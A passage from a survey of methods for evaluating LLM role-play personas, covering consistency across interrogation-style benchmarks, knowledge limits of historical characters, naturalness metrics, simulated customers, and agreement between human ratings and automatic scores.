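Neither score can detect a contradiction spread over several replies. One persona named her spouse, then said he had died in 2004, and later gave 2018 as the date on her marriage certificate. These statements conflict only when all three are taken together. The example comes from *PICON* (Kim, Im and colleagues, 2026), which borrows its method from a declassified 1954 CIA report on how the Hungarian secret police exposed false identities. The interrogators asked follow-up questions that built on earlier answers, confronted the suspect with outside facts, and had the suspect repeat the story.

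In the automated version, a session opens with ten questions about age, work, family and so on. GPT-5 then asks 40 more, each building on what the persona has already said. If the persona claims to have taught a certain course at Berkeley, the next question may be whether the post is full-time. Another model picks out claims that a web search could check, and the persona confirms that the search result is the thing it meant. The ten opening questions then come round again, and a model judge marks the whole log on three scores:

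- **Internal consistency** combines the share of turns with a substantive answer and the share of turns that contradict nothing said before.
- **External consistency** combines the share of turns that contain something to check and the share of those claims that the web evidence does not refute.
- **Retest consistency** is the share of opening questions that get the same answer at the end.

The first two scores use the harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower of two numbers, so a persona can't score well by dodging every question to avoid mistakes.

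Kim and colleagues tested ten personas from each of eight groups this way, along with 63 people answering as themselves. The groups were the Character.ai service, two models trained further for role-play (OpenCharacter and Consistent LLM), and five systems that gave Gemini 3 Flash its personas through prompts or retrieval. The last two columns of the table show the components of internal consistency.

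| Group | Internal | External | Retest | Turns without contradiction | Substantive answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| Nemotron Personas | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.71 |
| Human Simulacra | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| Character.ai | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.46 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| DeepPersona | 0.76 | 0.43 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.62 |
| Descriptive Persona | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.60 |
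| Twin 2K 500 | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.38 |
| Consistent LLM | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.96 | 0.20 |
| OpenCharacter | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.54 | 0.11 |

No group matched people on all three scores. Character.ai beat them on external consistency because its personas made more claims that could be checked. But web evidence also refuted more of those claims, leaving 79% unrefuted, compared with 95% for people. Its personas were also poor at repeating basic facts about themselves.

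The two specially trained models did worst, mostly because their replies were often irrelevant to the question. Their developers had reported high consistency using tests that did not penalise irrelevant replies. However, the result isn't a fair comparison of training with prompting, because all five prompted systems ran on the same capable model and the trained ones did not.

OpenCharacter's answers agreed more often across separate sessions (0.59) than between the start and end of one session (0.14), even though the earlier answers were still in the conversation and should have made the retest easy. Something about the long conversation seems to have made the answers less consistent, beyond any instability present at the start.

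### How consistent a character should be

People contradicted themselves in about 6% of turns, and five of the eight groups did so less often. Part of this difference arises because a persona that says little has little to contradict. Dividing the contradiction rate by the share of substantive answers roughly corrects for this, giving about 7% for people, 4% for Nemotron Personas and 20% for Consistent LLM. Four groups still had lower rates than people after this correction, but their evasiveness kept them from matching people on internal consistency.

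The human retest score of 0.94 is also lower than it should be. Some participants replied that they had already answered the question, which is natural after 50 questions, but the judge counted that reply as inconsistent.

A simulated survey respondent should therefore contradict itself about as often as people do, rather than never. If simulated respondents never contradict themselves, their data will be steadier than data from real people, and researchers may trust the results too much. The 63 participants give only a rough estimate of the human rate, because they were recruited through acquaintances, many were Korean, and all had to answer in English.

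The kind of slip also matters. A man who never learned to read might get his birth year wrong by a year or two, but he wouldn't forget whether he has a daughter. A simulated patient can misremember when the pain began, but should not deny a drug allergy and then describe a severe reaction to penicillin. A single error rate doesn't distinguish these cases, so a scorer has to record which facts changed. Game studios may reasonably want fewer slips than a real person makes, because players tend to read a contradiction as a clue or a bug.

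### What the character could not know

Peng and Shang asked a model playing Spartacus to recommend books on C++ programming, and it did. After they added a line saying that Spartacus has no idea of modern technology, it declined. They count both replies as faithful because some users enjoy hearing an ancient gladiator discuss modern subjects. Researchers testing knowledge limits therefore have to specify which limit they assume.

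Some limits on what a character should know depend on the point in the story. *TimeChara* (Ahn, Lee and colleagues, 2024) placed 14 characters from four series of novels at particular moments and asked about events that had not happened yet, events the character had missed and events the character had seen. For example, Ron saw Harry receive the Invisibility Cloak at Christmas in their first year, but Hermione did not. GPT-4o correctly answered 90% of the questions about witnessed events, 74% about missed events and 46% about future events, although the prompt told it not to mention anything after the character's point in the story.

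The model could usually work out the limits of the character's knowledge. When Ahn and colleagues had it first decide when the event happened and whether the character was there, then gave it the conclusion as a hint, its score on future events rose to 94.5%. Its personality score fell slightly, from 6.26 to 6.02 out of 7. The judge seemed to give higher scores to characters who told all they knew, so a developer who looked only at the personality score would have picked the version without the hint, which more often revealed knowledge the character should not have.

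In *CHARM*, Han, Park and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model that recognises a limit on its character's knowledge also keeps to it. They asked a model playing Shakespeare whether he knows Beth Harmon, the chess prodigy of a recent television drama. In a separate run, they asked who taught her to play and offered five answers, including "I cannot answer that question". The table shows how often a model recognised the limit in the first run but did not choose that option in the second.

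| Model | Modern things, such as smartphones | Named people and characters |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 78.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.5% | 87.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 6.8% | 55.6% |

The newer models almost never let historical characters discuss smartphones, but they still answer questions about named people. GPT-5.5 did this even when it had recognised the limit on a character's knowledge. In 519 cases it recognised the limit and picked the correct fact, and in 510 of those it also gave the fact when playing the other character. The multiple-choice format may explain some of this, since a question about Beth Harmon looks like a quiz and the model may have answered it as one.

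*Concept Incongruence* (Bai, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tested models playing 100 dead historical figures with questions about American presidents. When the questions concerned the time after the character's death, Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined only 9.6% of the time and a small Llama model 18.7%. The prompt matters here too, because it told the models to output only the answer, which discourages declining. The replies that declined and then answered anyway are more revealing. In one, Marie Curie says she doesn't know who the 46th president is, so she asks her husband, and "he told me it's Joe Biden".

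Declining to answer is also only part of the task. Tom shouldn't know about antibiotics, but he should have some idea about fevers that fits his time and class. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 866 questions built from English-language texts of 1831 to 1930. Only 62 of them test whether the model declines to give information that nobody had yet. Most of the rest ask what a particular kind of writer would have said.

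The date a character lived is often not enough to determine what the character should say. When asked how important the British politician Macaulay was to Western education in India, a nationalist historian in 1922 replied that Indians had taken the lead before him. A colonial commission had credited Macaulay with a decisive role in 1882. A model that plays the historian and gives the commission's view misrepresents what he thought, even if it uses no modern facts.

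None of the models Underwood and colleagues tested was fully persuasive. Reasoning models could usually reject their own weak answers when these appeared among several options, so here too they were better at recognising weak answers than at avoiding them.

Another approach is to train a model only on old text, so that it has no modern knowledge to hold back. On *Chronologic*, such models did best at assigning high probability to genuine period answers, but commercial models generated better answers. Modern information is also hard to keep out of the training data. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) reports that later knowledge remained in the model despite extensive filtering, and traces some of it to details in the documents' metadata.

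### Whether the model believes the character

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) examines whether role-play changes what a model treats as true, for example when a model playing Darwin says that light travels through the ether. The study applied truth probes to two open models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B. These probes are simple classifiers trained to tell true statements from false ones by the model's internal activity as it processes them. On the study's scale, 0 is the average for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones.

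The researchers had models play ten historical figures and five typical people of past eras, using prompts, examples in the conversation, or further training on 300 in-character answers. For each character, they collected false statements the person would have believed and false statements on the same topics that the person would have rejected.

All these methods produced convincing characters but little internal change. After the further training, the false beliefs of the character's era moved up the scale by only 0.05 in the larger model. Role-play did have some effect, since the probe still scored beliefs the character would have held as less false than comparable claims the character would have rejected.

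The model's behaviour was consistent with this. The researchers had the trained Llama model assert one of the character's false beliefs and then replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." It stood by the claim 14% of the time, and when it backed down, it often stayed in character. A general tendency to back down can't fully explain this, because the model stood by true beliefs from the same era 65% of the time.

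A more intensive method, which trains the character's worldview into the model using comparisons of replies and self-descriptions, gave a different result. The larger model then defended the false beliefs 62% of the time, and their scores on the probe's scale rose by 0.12. A third method, training on harmful material that makes a model misbehave generally, shifted the scores of false statements about historical atrocities by 0.28. The probe can therefore detect shifts, which makes the small figure for ordinary role-play more credible.

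The study shows that a confident statement in character is poor evidence of a change in what the model represents as true. The modern facts stay available while the character speaks, which is consistent with the leaks in the tests of knowledge limits, but Sturgeon and colleagues did not test whether this availability causes the leaks. A probe is also only an indirect measure of belief. It may detect how plausible or coherent a statement is, and its scores only weakly predicted which claims a model would defend (a correlation of 0.21). The statements concerned the world, including the ether, rather than the speaker, so the results don't show how a model represents Tom's inability to read.

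## Naturalness: whether a reply reads like a person wrote it

A reply can fit the character and contradict nothing but still be something nobody would say, as when Tom recites his own description in Reply D. Judging naturalness means comparing a reply with what people say, and the persona description helps little with that.

Naturalness is different from fluency, which means that the grammar is sound and one sentence leads to the next. The bulleted advice in reply A is fluent but out of place in a ship's galley. Naturalness is also different from quality. A customer who types "wheres my refund" has written a natural message but a bad one, with no order number and a missing apostrophe. A support agent would find it easier to handle a full sentence with an order number and a thank-you, but a company that tests its agent only on messages like that won't find out how it handles messages like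 the first.

Naturalness can also conflict with fidelity to the character. If a novelist invents an alien who announces its heart rate before every sentence, a faithful performance will not sound like a person, so a low naturalness score does not indicate a fault.

### One reply and many

Naturalness is partly a property of a set of replies. One cook could naturally say, "Lie down. Drink the broth I bring you." If a hundred simulated cooks all say it, the set is unnatural even though each reply is natural on its own, because real cooks would not all offer broth.

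Some habits show up only across many texts. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) counted four-word sequences and found "one of the most" 2,787 times in model-written text and 870 times in its large collection of human writing. No reader of a single text would object to the phrase. In an analysis of more than 880,000 texts, described in Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), Zhivar Sourati and colleagues found that language models make writing styles more alike while leaving the overall meaning intact. This similarity could hide clues to a writer's identity and personality, which a persona is supposed to supply.

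A fair test also has to allow for differences between people. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) measures how far a model's continuation of a text is from the human one, then divides that distance by the typical difference between two consecutive passages of human text. It justifies this by arguing that human texts vary, so a model whose texts are much more uniform has failed to imitate them.

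### Asking readers

The most direct method is to ask a person or a model judge to rate how human a reply sounds, for example from 1 to 5. Model judges can give higher ratings than people do. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, GPT-5.1 rated a support agent's human-likeness 1.11 points higher, on a short scale, than the people who had talked to it did.

The wording of the question matters with human raters too. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026), 100 people wrote essays on whether money leads to happiness, some with access to a model. Those who relied on it heavily said their essays were much less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied with them as people who wrote alone, so asking only about satisfaction would not have revealed the change.

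A Turing-style test replaces the rating with a guess about who wrote the text, and the results depend heavily on how researchers set it up. *ChatGPT-generated texts show authorship traits that identify them as non-human* (Dentella, Huang and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which people took GPT-4 for a human 54% of the time. The psychology students described earlier also failed to identify most of the virtual patients. But in *TRACER* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026), annotators compared two customer-service conversations side by side, one with a real customer and one with a simulated customer who had the same profile. They picked out general-purpose models in over 98% of cases, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

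Those annotators had a real conversation to compare with, experience in labelling data and a guide to the usual signs. Their test shows that a difference exists. Giving single conversations to untrained readers shows whether most people would notice it, which is mainly what a game studio needs to know. A company that tests software on simulated customers needs the test with trained annotators, because its software may react to differences that a casual reader would miss.

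The paper's simulator, also called TRACER, is a small model trained on real customer conversations and then rewarded for following the course of real ones. Annotators identified it 49.5% of the time, no better than chance. They identified a version with only the first stage of training 61.8% of the time, still fairly close to chance. However, only 12% of the customers it simulated gave their contact details, compared with 51% of real customers, so a simulator can sound nearly human and still make very different decisions.

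### Detectors

Machine-text detectors automatically guess whether a person or a language model wrote a text. Some use the probabilities a language model assigns to the words, and others are classifiers trained on linguistic features. Pangram, a commercial detector, estimated that language models wrote 21% of about 75,000 peer reviews for a 2026 machine-learning conference. Abdulhai and colleagues used Pangram's labels to compare human and machine reviews, and acknowledge that its errors could introduce false patterns.

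Using an AI-text detector to measure naturalness costs little, and the same text always gets the same result. But the result doesn't show what is unnatural about a reply, and the detector may rely on traces that no reader would notice. A developer who tunes a persona until the detector stops flagging it may have removed only those traces. A few spelling mistakes could also get a persona's replies past the detector, even if they still sound like an assistant's.

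### Counting grammar

Linguists call the style suited to a situation a register. Conversation, news reports and research papers are different registers, and long nouns as frequent as those in a research paper would sound strange in conversation. To compare registers, researchers often use the linguist Douglas Biber's 1988 list of 67 language features, which includes past-tense verbs, nominalizations (nouns such as "recommendation", from "recommend") and present participial clauses, as in "Leaning on the rail, he lit his pipe".

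A program counts linguistic features in a text. Features that tend to occur together form broader dimensions, one of which runs from involved language, typical of chat, to informational language, typical of reports. The counts show how a model's writing differs from human writing, which a detector's label does not.

Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026), in *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, combine the counts into one distance, called maximum mean discrepancy. Each text becomes a point with 67 coordinates. A similarity function *k* gives 1 for two identical points and falls toward 0 as they move apart. The distance compares average similarities within and between the two collections:

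$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \overline{k(h,h')} + \overline{k(m,m')} - 2\,\overline{k(h,m)}$$

Here *h* stands for human texts, *m* for model texts, and the bars for averages over all pairs. If the two collections have the same distribution, a human text is as similar to a model text as to another human text, and the result is close to zero.

This distance can detect a difference between two sets of replies even when their averages match. Suppose half of a ship's crew answer questions in 2 words and the other half in 20, while a model always answers in 11. Both average 11 words. If two replies have a similarity of 1 when their lengths are equal, 0.6 when they differ by 9 words and 0.13 when they differ by 18, the average similarity is 0.565 within the crew, 1 within the model's replies and 0.6 between the two. The squared distance is 0.565 + 1 − 2 × 0.6 = 0.365. It would be zero if the model also gave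 half its answers in 2 words and half in 20.

Nieth and colleagues took 600 texts from each of five registers: recorded conversation, introductions to research papers, how-to articles, amateur stories and news. They described the situation of each text to seven open instruction-tuned models, without showing them the text, and had the models write their own. The results bear on role-play because a persona prompt also describes a situation, and the model has to infer how someone would talk in it.

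In every register, each model's texts were further from the human texts than two sets of human texts were from each other. The gap was generally many times larger for conversation than for how-to articles. Qwen models came closest in conversation, stories and news, and Apertus 70B came closest in the other two registers. Larger models weren't reliably closer, and including up to three human examples in the prompt usually helped only a little.

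The method needs texts of about 400 tokens for stable counts, so it can't score a fourteen-word reply from Tom. A scorer would have to pool many of his replies and compare them with human speech, but no collection of recorded talk by ships' cooks in 1893 exists.

### Eval4Sim: penalties on both sides

On many measures, more is better, which is why reply D came out ahead in the earlier counts of persona details. *EVAL4SIM* (Bao, Perez and colleagues, 2026) instead uses human conversations as the target and deducts points for deviating from them in either direction. It scores three things against PersonaChat, the crowd workers' conversations from the previous section.

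**Adherence** is how easily a conversation can be traced to the speaker's persona. A search program receives a persona description and ranks a pool of conversations, only one of which is the right one. The program earns 1 if it ranks that conversation first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on. With human conversations, the average is nearly perfect in small pools but falls to about 0.3 when the pool contains 1,000 wrong ones. People reveal only part of their persona as they chat. A simulator that keeps saying "As a teacher, I..." is easier to trace than a person, and loses points for it. The formula is

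$$A = \frac{\sum_i w_i a_i b_i}{\max\left(\sum_i w_i a_i^2,\ \sum_i w_i b_i^2\right)}$$

where *a* is the human result at each pool size, *b* the simulator's, and *w* a weight for the uneven spacing of the sizes. A simulator whose results are 80% of the human ones throughout scores 0.8, and so does one whose results are 125% of them.

**Consistency** here refers to style rather than facts. A program compares the four-character sequences in two samples of text and estimates whether the same persona produced both. Its success rate should match the rate for human speakers. If *s* is the simulator's result and *r* the human one, the score is

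$$1 - \frac{\lvert s - r \rvert}{r}$$

**Naturalness** relies on the labels of entailment, neutrality and contradiction described in the previous section. Coherence, *CS*, gives each turn 1 if the previous turn entails it, 0.5 if the two are neutral and 0 if they conflict. Two further numbers are the share of comparisons in which an utterance contradicts the persona (*PCR*) and the share in which it contradicts something the speaker said within the last five turns (*SCR*). The raw score is

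$$N = 0.565\,CS + 0.126\,(1 - PCR) + 0.309\,(1 - SCR)$$

The weights reflect how much each component varies between human conversations. The formula used for consistency then turns *N* into a similarity to people.

Bao and colleagues scored ten collections of simulated conversations. They made eight of these by prompting eight open models with PersonaChat's personas. The other two, SPC and SPC-New, are older datasets for which one model wrote candidate conversations and another selected among them. A score of 1 means the same result as PersonaChat.

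| Collection | Adherence | Consistency of style | Naturalness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B | 0.974 | 0.917 | 0.962 | 0.951 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.983 | 0.877 | 0.959 | 0.940 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.948 | 0.901 | 0.962 | 0.937 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.912 | 0.946 | 0.951 | 0.936 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.919 | 0.976 | 0.892 | 0.929 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.970 | 0.874 | 0.919 | 0.921 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.918 | 0.867 | 0.953 | 0.913 |
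| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.840 | 0.919 | 0.932 | 0.897 |
| SPC | 0.811 | 0.955 | 0.904 | 0.890 |
| SPC-New | 0.837 | 0.953 | 0.874 | 0.888 |

The naturalness scores are 3.8% to 12.6% below the human reference. No collection scored best on every measure. Qwen3 14B came closest to people in how consistent its speakers' styles were but ranked ninth of ten for naturalness, and Gemma 3 4B beat the much larger 27B version overall. Qwen3 1.7B was penalized for overshooting because its personas were easier to tell apart by style than PersonaChat's human speakers.

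The simulators look closer to people on these scores than on the grammar counts, partly because the scores measure something else. A conversation between two relentlessly polite speakers can score well for naturalness as long as its turns follow from one another and neither speaker contradicts themselves. None of the three scores counts length either, although messages averaged about 12 words in PersonaChat and 17 to 22 in seven of the eight collections from prompted models. The score of 0.962 is also hard to interpret, because Bao and colleagues don't report what a second set of human conversations would score.

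PersonaChat consists of friendly conversations between strangers, so someone testing how a model plays angry customers would need a different reference. The framework accepts any set of human conversations with persona descriptions.

### The style of default replies

*Do LLMs write like humans?* (Reinhart, Markey and colleagues, 2024) compared models' grammar before and after instruction tuning. Six models, including GPT-4o and versions of Llama, each read 500 words of a human text and wrote the next 500. According to the summary in *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025), the instruction-tuned models used present participial clauses two to five times as often as people, and nominalizations 1.5 to 2 times as often. GPT-4o and its smaller version used "camaraderie" and "palpable" more than 100 times as often as people did. A classifier choosing between the six models and a person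 identified the writer of a text correctly 66% of the time, compared with about 14% for guessing.

This style is better described as dense than as formal, with much of the information packed into nouns and the words attached to them. Formal prose often uses passives with no agent, such as "the soup was burnt", but GPT-4o used them about half as often as people did.

The journal version, *Do LLMs write like humans?* (2025), reports that instruction-tuned models differed more from human writing than the Llama base models did, and that the differences from human writing persisted in larger models. This suggests that post-training produces much of the style. However, the comparison favours base models, because they learned to continue text and the human opening shows them which style to continue.

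Nieth and colleagues found much the same grammar when they gave models only a description of the situation. Every model used nominalizations and participial clauses more often than people did in every register, except for the Qwen models in stories. All models also used longer words than people. In conversation, their language was less involved than people's, and they used more constructions such as "the ship on which he sailed", where most speakers would say "the ship he sailed on". The models' texts varied less than human ones in four registers, but more in conversation.

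Nieth and colleagues also suggest that more instruction tuning may make a model's grammar less human-like. Apertus, tuned on about 4 million examples, had grammar closer to people's than Llama 3.3, tuned on over 10 million, in every register except conversation. This is weak evidence because it compares only two models, which differ in many other ways, and conversation is the register that matters most for role-play.

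ChatGPT-3.5 already wrote in the noun-heavy style. Dentella and colleagues had it write college essays and encyclopedia entries, which people write differently. With one prompt, the model's use of common grammatical words hardly differed between the two kinds of text. With a second prompt, it differed more, but still less than in the human texts.

A model can also impose its style on someone else's writing. Abdulhai and colleagues used 86 essays about self-driving cars that students wrote in 2021 and revised after an expert commented on them. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku.

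| Reviser and instruction | Pronouns | Adjectives |
|---|---|---|
| Students | Typically under 5% change | Typically under 5% change |
| Models, general revision | 40–60% fewer | 57–90% more |
| Models, minimal edits | 31–56% fewer | 40–87% more |

Telling the models to make only the necessary corrections barely helped. One expanded essay lost the student's aside comparing the cars to *Back to the Future*. The lost pronouns matter for role-play because "I" and "you" show that one person is talking to another. Editing isn't role-play, but both require the model to write in a voice other than its own, and here it had a whole essay in that voice to follow.

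### Simulated customers

Customer messages are a hard test of naturalness because they are short, informal and often ill-tempered. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* had 451 people and 31 models play customers talking to the same airline and retail support agent on 165 tasks. GPT-4o sent far fewer short turns than people and far more polite ones. It expressed uncertainty in 14.6% of its turns, twice the human rate, even when its instructions were clear.

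Simulated customers tend to give their name, email address and order number at once, while a real customer might just say that she needs help with a return. Simulated customers also seldom accuse the agent of anything when it makes a mistake. These habits make the agent's job easier. The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers.

*Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found excess politeness in more recent models too. Its benchmark, OmniBehavior, uses three months of activity by 200 users of the video platform Kuaishou, including their chats with customer service. Given a user's history and the situation, a model predicts what that user will say. The simulated users scored higher than real ones on politeness markers, hedging, avoiding blame, controlling emotion and saving face. They typically used phrases like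 "Could you" and "May I ask", while real customers favoured words such as "Refund", "Fake", "Broken" and "Hurry up".

In OmniBehavior, a model judge labelled the simulated customers' messages mostly neutral or positive, although real customers were often strongly negative. The models had each customer's history, so a lack of information about the person doesn't explain the politeness. OmniBehavior also measures the ratio of variation in one user's actions over time, such as likes and shares, to variation between users. This ratio was about 0.29 for real users and 0.7 to 0.87 for simulated ones, so the simulated users were much harder to tell apart.

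The annotators in the TRACER study also chose reasons why each simulated customer seemed non-human. They could pick more than one.

| Reason | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | Doubao Seed Character | TRACER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No human imperfections | 96.6% | 98.8% | 93.8% | 3.0% |
| Too much information at once | 87.2% | 78.2% | 78.4% | 0.8% |
| Too cooperative | 81.0% | 85.8% | 82.2% | 27.2% |
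| Sentences too neatly structured | 43.4% | 50.6% | 41.2% | 17.0% |
| Out of character | 38.4% | 46.2% | 42.8% | 1.4% |
| Mechanical replies | 8.0% | 82.4% | 61.8% | 4.4% |
| Reads like a written document | 4.0% | 1.4% | 1.2% | 4.0% |
| Too polite | 0.4% | 14.0% | 2.8% | 0.2% |

"Imperfections" means typos, filler words, slang and careless punctuation. Doubao Seed Character, a model built for role-play, did little better than the general-purpose models.

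The annotators' guide listed these signs in advance, which probably made annotators more likely to choose some of them. But that can't explain the low figures for politeness, because the guide also named excessive politeness as a key sign of a machine.

### Formality, politeness or length

None of these studies varies length, politeness or formality while holding the other two fixed, so we can't tell how much of the gap each accounts for. The three also overlap. If Tom answers a question about supper with "Supper will be served at six o'clock, and please let me know if you need anything else" instead of "Six", the reply is longer, more polite and more formal.

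Some comparisons do separate them. The customer study scores each habit by how close the model's rate, *M*, is to the human rate, *H*:

$$\mathrm{Dice} = \frac{2\min(M, H)}{M + H} \times 100$$

By this formula, GPT-4o scores about 7 out of 100 for short turns (1.0% of its turns, against 29.0% of people's) and about 48 for polite turns (49.0% against 15.3%). The lack of short turns is therefore the larger discrepancy, at least for this model and task.

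Average length can hide a lack of variation. A model can match the human average with medium-length turns and never send a one-word answer, as in the example of the ship's crew. The simulated customers in *Lost in Simulation* used about as many words per turn as real ones, and GPT-4o's simulated patients were slightly briefer than human ones. The TRACER annotators' complaint about too much information at once is related, since a customer who writes "it's broken" and waits for a question will have short turns.

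Length and formality can also vary independently. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) compared peer reviews by people, which averaged 155 words, with reviews by 12 models. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the longest reviews, averaging 516 words, but they scored at school grade 13.7 on a standard readability formula, close to the human 13.1. Llama 3.3 70B wrote the shortest of the models' reviews, averaging 194 words, but they scored at grade 25.4. Shortening replies would bring Claude Haiku 4.5 closer to people but do little for Llama 3.3 70B.

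The simulated customers are clearly too polite, which is easy to measure, but the TRACER annotators rarely objected to this. They objected far more often to customers who were too cooperative. A customer can be cooperative without a single "please", by answering every question fully and accepting every suggestion, so removing polite words from a simulator's messages would improve the word counts without fixing that problem. A reply can also sound conversational and still be suspiciously tidy, since the annotators rarely complained of a written style but nearly always complained of missing imperfections.

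### Newer models

The customer study measured how similar models' communication style, including politeness and length, was to people's, on a scale out of 100. Groups of people compared with one another scored 87.4. GPT-4o scored 31.5, GPT-5 scored 49.7 and GPT-5.1 scored 47.3, so GPT-5 closed about a third of the gap between GPT-4o and people, and GPT-5.1 made no further progress. The open model Qwen3-235B scored higher than all three, at 60.8. Four models trained to imitate users or human behaviour, including UserLM-8B, scored between 30 and 38.

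The researchers also rewrote the prompt for GPT-5 mini based on their findings and tested it on 50 tasks. Some of the model's habits became more like people's, but the overall similarity score, which also covers task outcomes and ratings of the agent, fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

OmniBehavior found excess politeness in models from late 2025, and TRACER's annotators almost always spotted models including Gemini 3.1 Pro, from 2026. General-purpose models up to that generation had only partly narrowed the gap in style with human writing. TRACER started from a 7-billion-parameter model much weaker than Gemini, but did far better after training on real customers' conversations.

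## How well human ratings and automatic scores agree

An automatic score is useful only if it roughly matches how people would judge the same replies. To check this, researchers ask people to judge a sample of the replies and compare their judgments with the scores. The human judgments need checking too, because people disagree, and their answers depend on the question they are asked and how well they know the character.

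### Asking people

Researchers have people either rate each reply on a scale or choose the better of two replies. Ratings show how good a reply is, but people use scales differently, so one person's 3 may be another's 4. Ratings also reveal little about which reply is best if nearly every reply gets a 4 or a 5. Choosing between two replies avoids both problems but doesn't show whether either is good. For example, a rater comparing reply A, the polite list, with reply B, the stage pirate, has to pick one even though neither sounds like Tom.

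Raters also have to know the character. Anyone can learn the five sentences about Tom, but raters can only judge an imitation of a real person if they know that person. In *From Memory to Behavior*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had models answer followers' comments in the style of Taiwanese financial influencers. They recruited nine people who had worked with one of the influencers for several years to judge the replies written in that influencer's style.

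As a check on the raters, each person ranked three replies by how close they seemed to what the influencer had written. One of the three was the influencer's real reply, which the researchers didn't reveal. They dropped anyone who ranked it last more than 30% of the time. Random ranking would put it last about a third of the time, so raters only had to do slightly better than chance, but just three of the nine did. The influencer's replies average about 12 characters of Chinese, which gives raters little evidence of who wrote them. Even the three who passed ranked the better of two simulators' replies as highly as the real ones.

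### One negotiation, two kinds of question

Lu, Jeuring and Gatt (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues*, used both human ratings and automatic scores on the same replies. They used a negotiation exercise from a communication-training software company, in which the user plays a customer renewing a software contract and the program plays the supplier. For 23 of the supplier's turns, they had two replies, one from the exercise's script and one from a small Llama 3 model that they had fine-tuned on 90 training scenarios.

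Half of the 38 participants came from the researchers' social networks and half from Prolific, a website for recruiting research participants. Each saw 11 or 12 of the turns and chose which of two replies better fitted the conversation. They then rated both replies on six scales, producing 874 sets of ratings. The table shows how the ratings changed with each turn. The column for the model's replies is the sum of the other two, as is usually the case in regressions of this kind.

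| Scale | Range | Scripted replies | Model's replies | Model relative to script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understandable | 0–1 | +0.004 | −0.001 | −0.005 |
| Natural | 1–3 | +0.016 | −0.005 | −0.021 |
| Maintains context | 1–3 | +0.016 | −0.004 | −0.020 |
| Interesting | 1–3 | +0.022 | +0.004 | −0.018 |
| Uses background knowledge | 0–1 | +0.012 | −0.001 | −0.013 |
| Overall quality | 1–5 | +0.027 | −0.002 | −0.029 |

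The model's ratings fell relative to the script's on every scale. For naturalness, the difference grew by 0.021 points a turn, or nearly half a point over the conversation. The model's own ratings barely changed, and the gap widened mainly because the scripted replies got better ratings. These figures don't support Lu and colleagues' conclusion that the model's replies degraded sharply. The user's lines always followed the script, which may have increasingly favored the scripted replies as the conversation went on.

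The choices between replies show no such trend. In 20 of the 23 turns, fewer than half of the participants preferred the model's reply, but the share didn't change significantly over the conversation (p = 0.504). Each share comes from about 19 people and depends heavily on the pair of replies being compared, so a slow change could easily go undetected. In turn 12, where the scripted supplier offers a free consultant for two weeks and the model's supplier refuses any discount, only 5% preferred the model's reply. The model's highest share was 68%, in turn 19, where its supplier would go down to a 15% price rise and the scripted one insisted on 16%. Participants were playing the customer, so they may have preferred the reply that offered the better deal.

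Ratings of overall quality correlated most closely with how interesting a reply was (0.66), followed by how well it continued the conversation (0.57) and how natural it was (0.50). None of the scales directly measures whether the reply fits the character, so an overall rating could favour an entertaining reply over a faithful one. In a separate discussion, two of the company's instructional designers objected to defensive or uncooperative replies even when these were plausible in context, as they might well be from a supplier justifying a price rise.

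The study covers only one scenario. Its human replies are polished lines from the path the exercise's designers consider best practice, rather than spontaneous speech. The only model that wrote replies was an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, which is far weaker than current models. The study is therefore better evidence about how to collect human judgements than about how well models now perform.

### Agreement beyond chance

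Suppose a model judge and a person each mark the same 100 of Tom's replies as in character or not. The judge marks 70 as in character, the person marks 60, and they give the same verdict on 80.

| | Person passes | Person fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 55 | 15 | 70 |
| Judge fails | 5 | 25 | 30 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Agreement of 80% sounds good, but two scorers who passed replies at random at these rates would also agree fairly often. They would both pass 0.7 × 0.6 = 42% of the replies and both fail 0.3 × 0.4 = 12%, so they would agree on 54%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement the scorers covered:

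$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.80 - 0.54}{1 - 0.54} \approx 0.57$$

Here *p*<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement and *p*<sub>e</sub> the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

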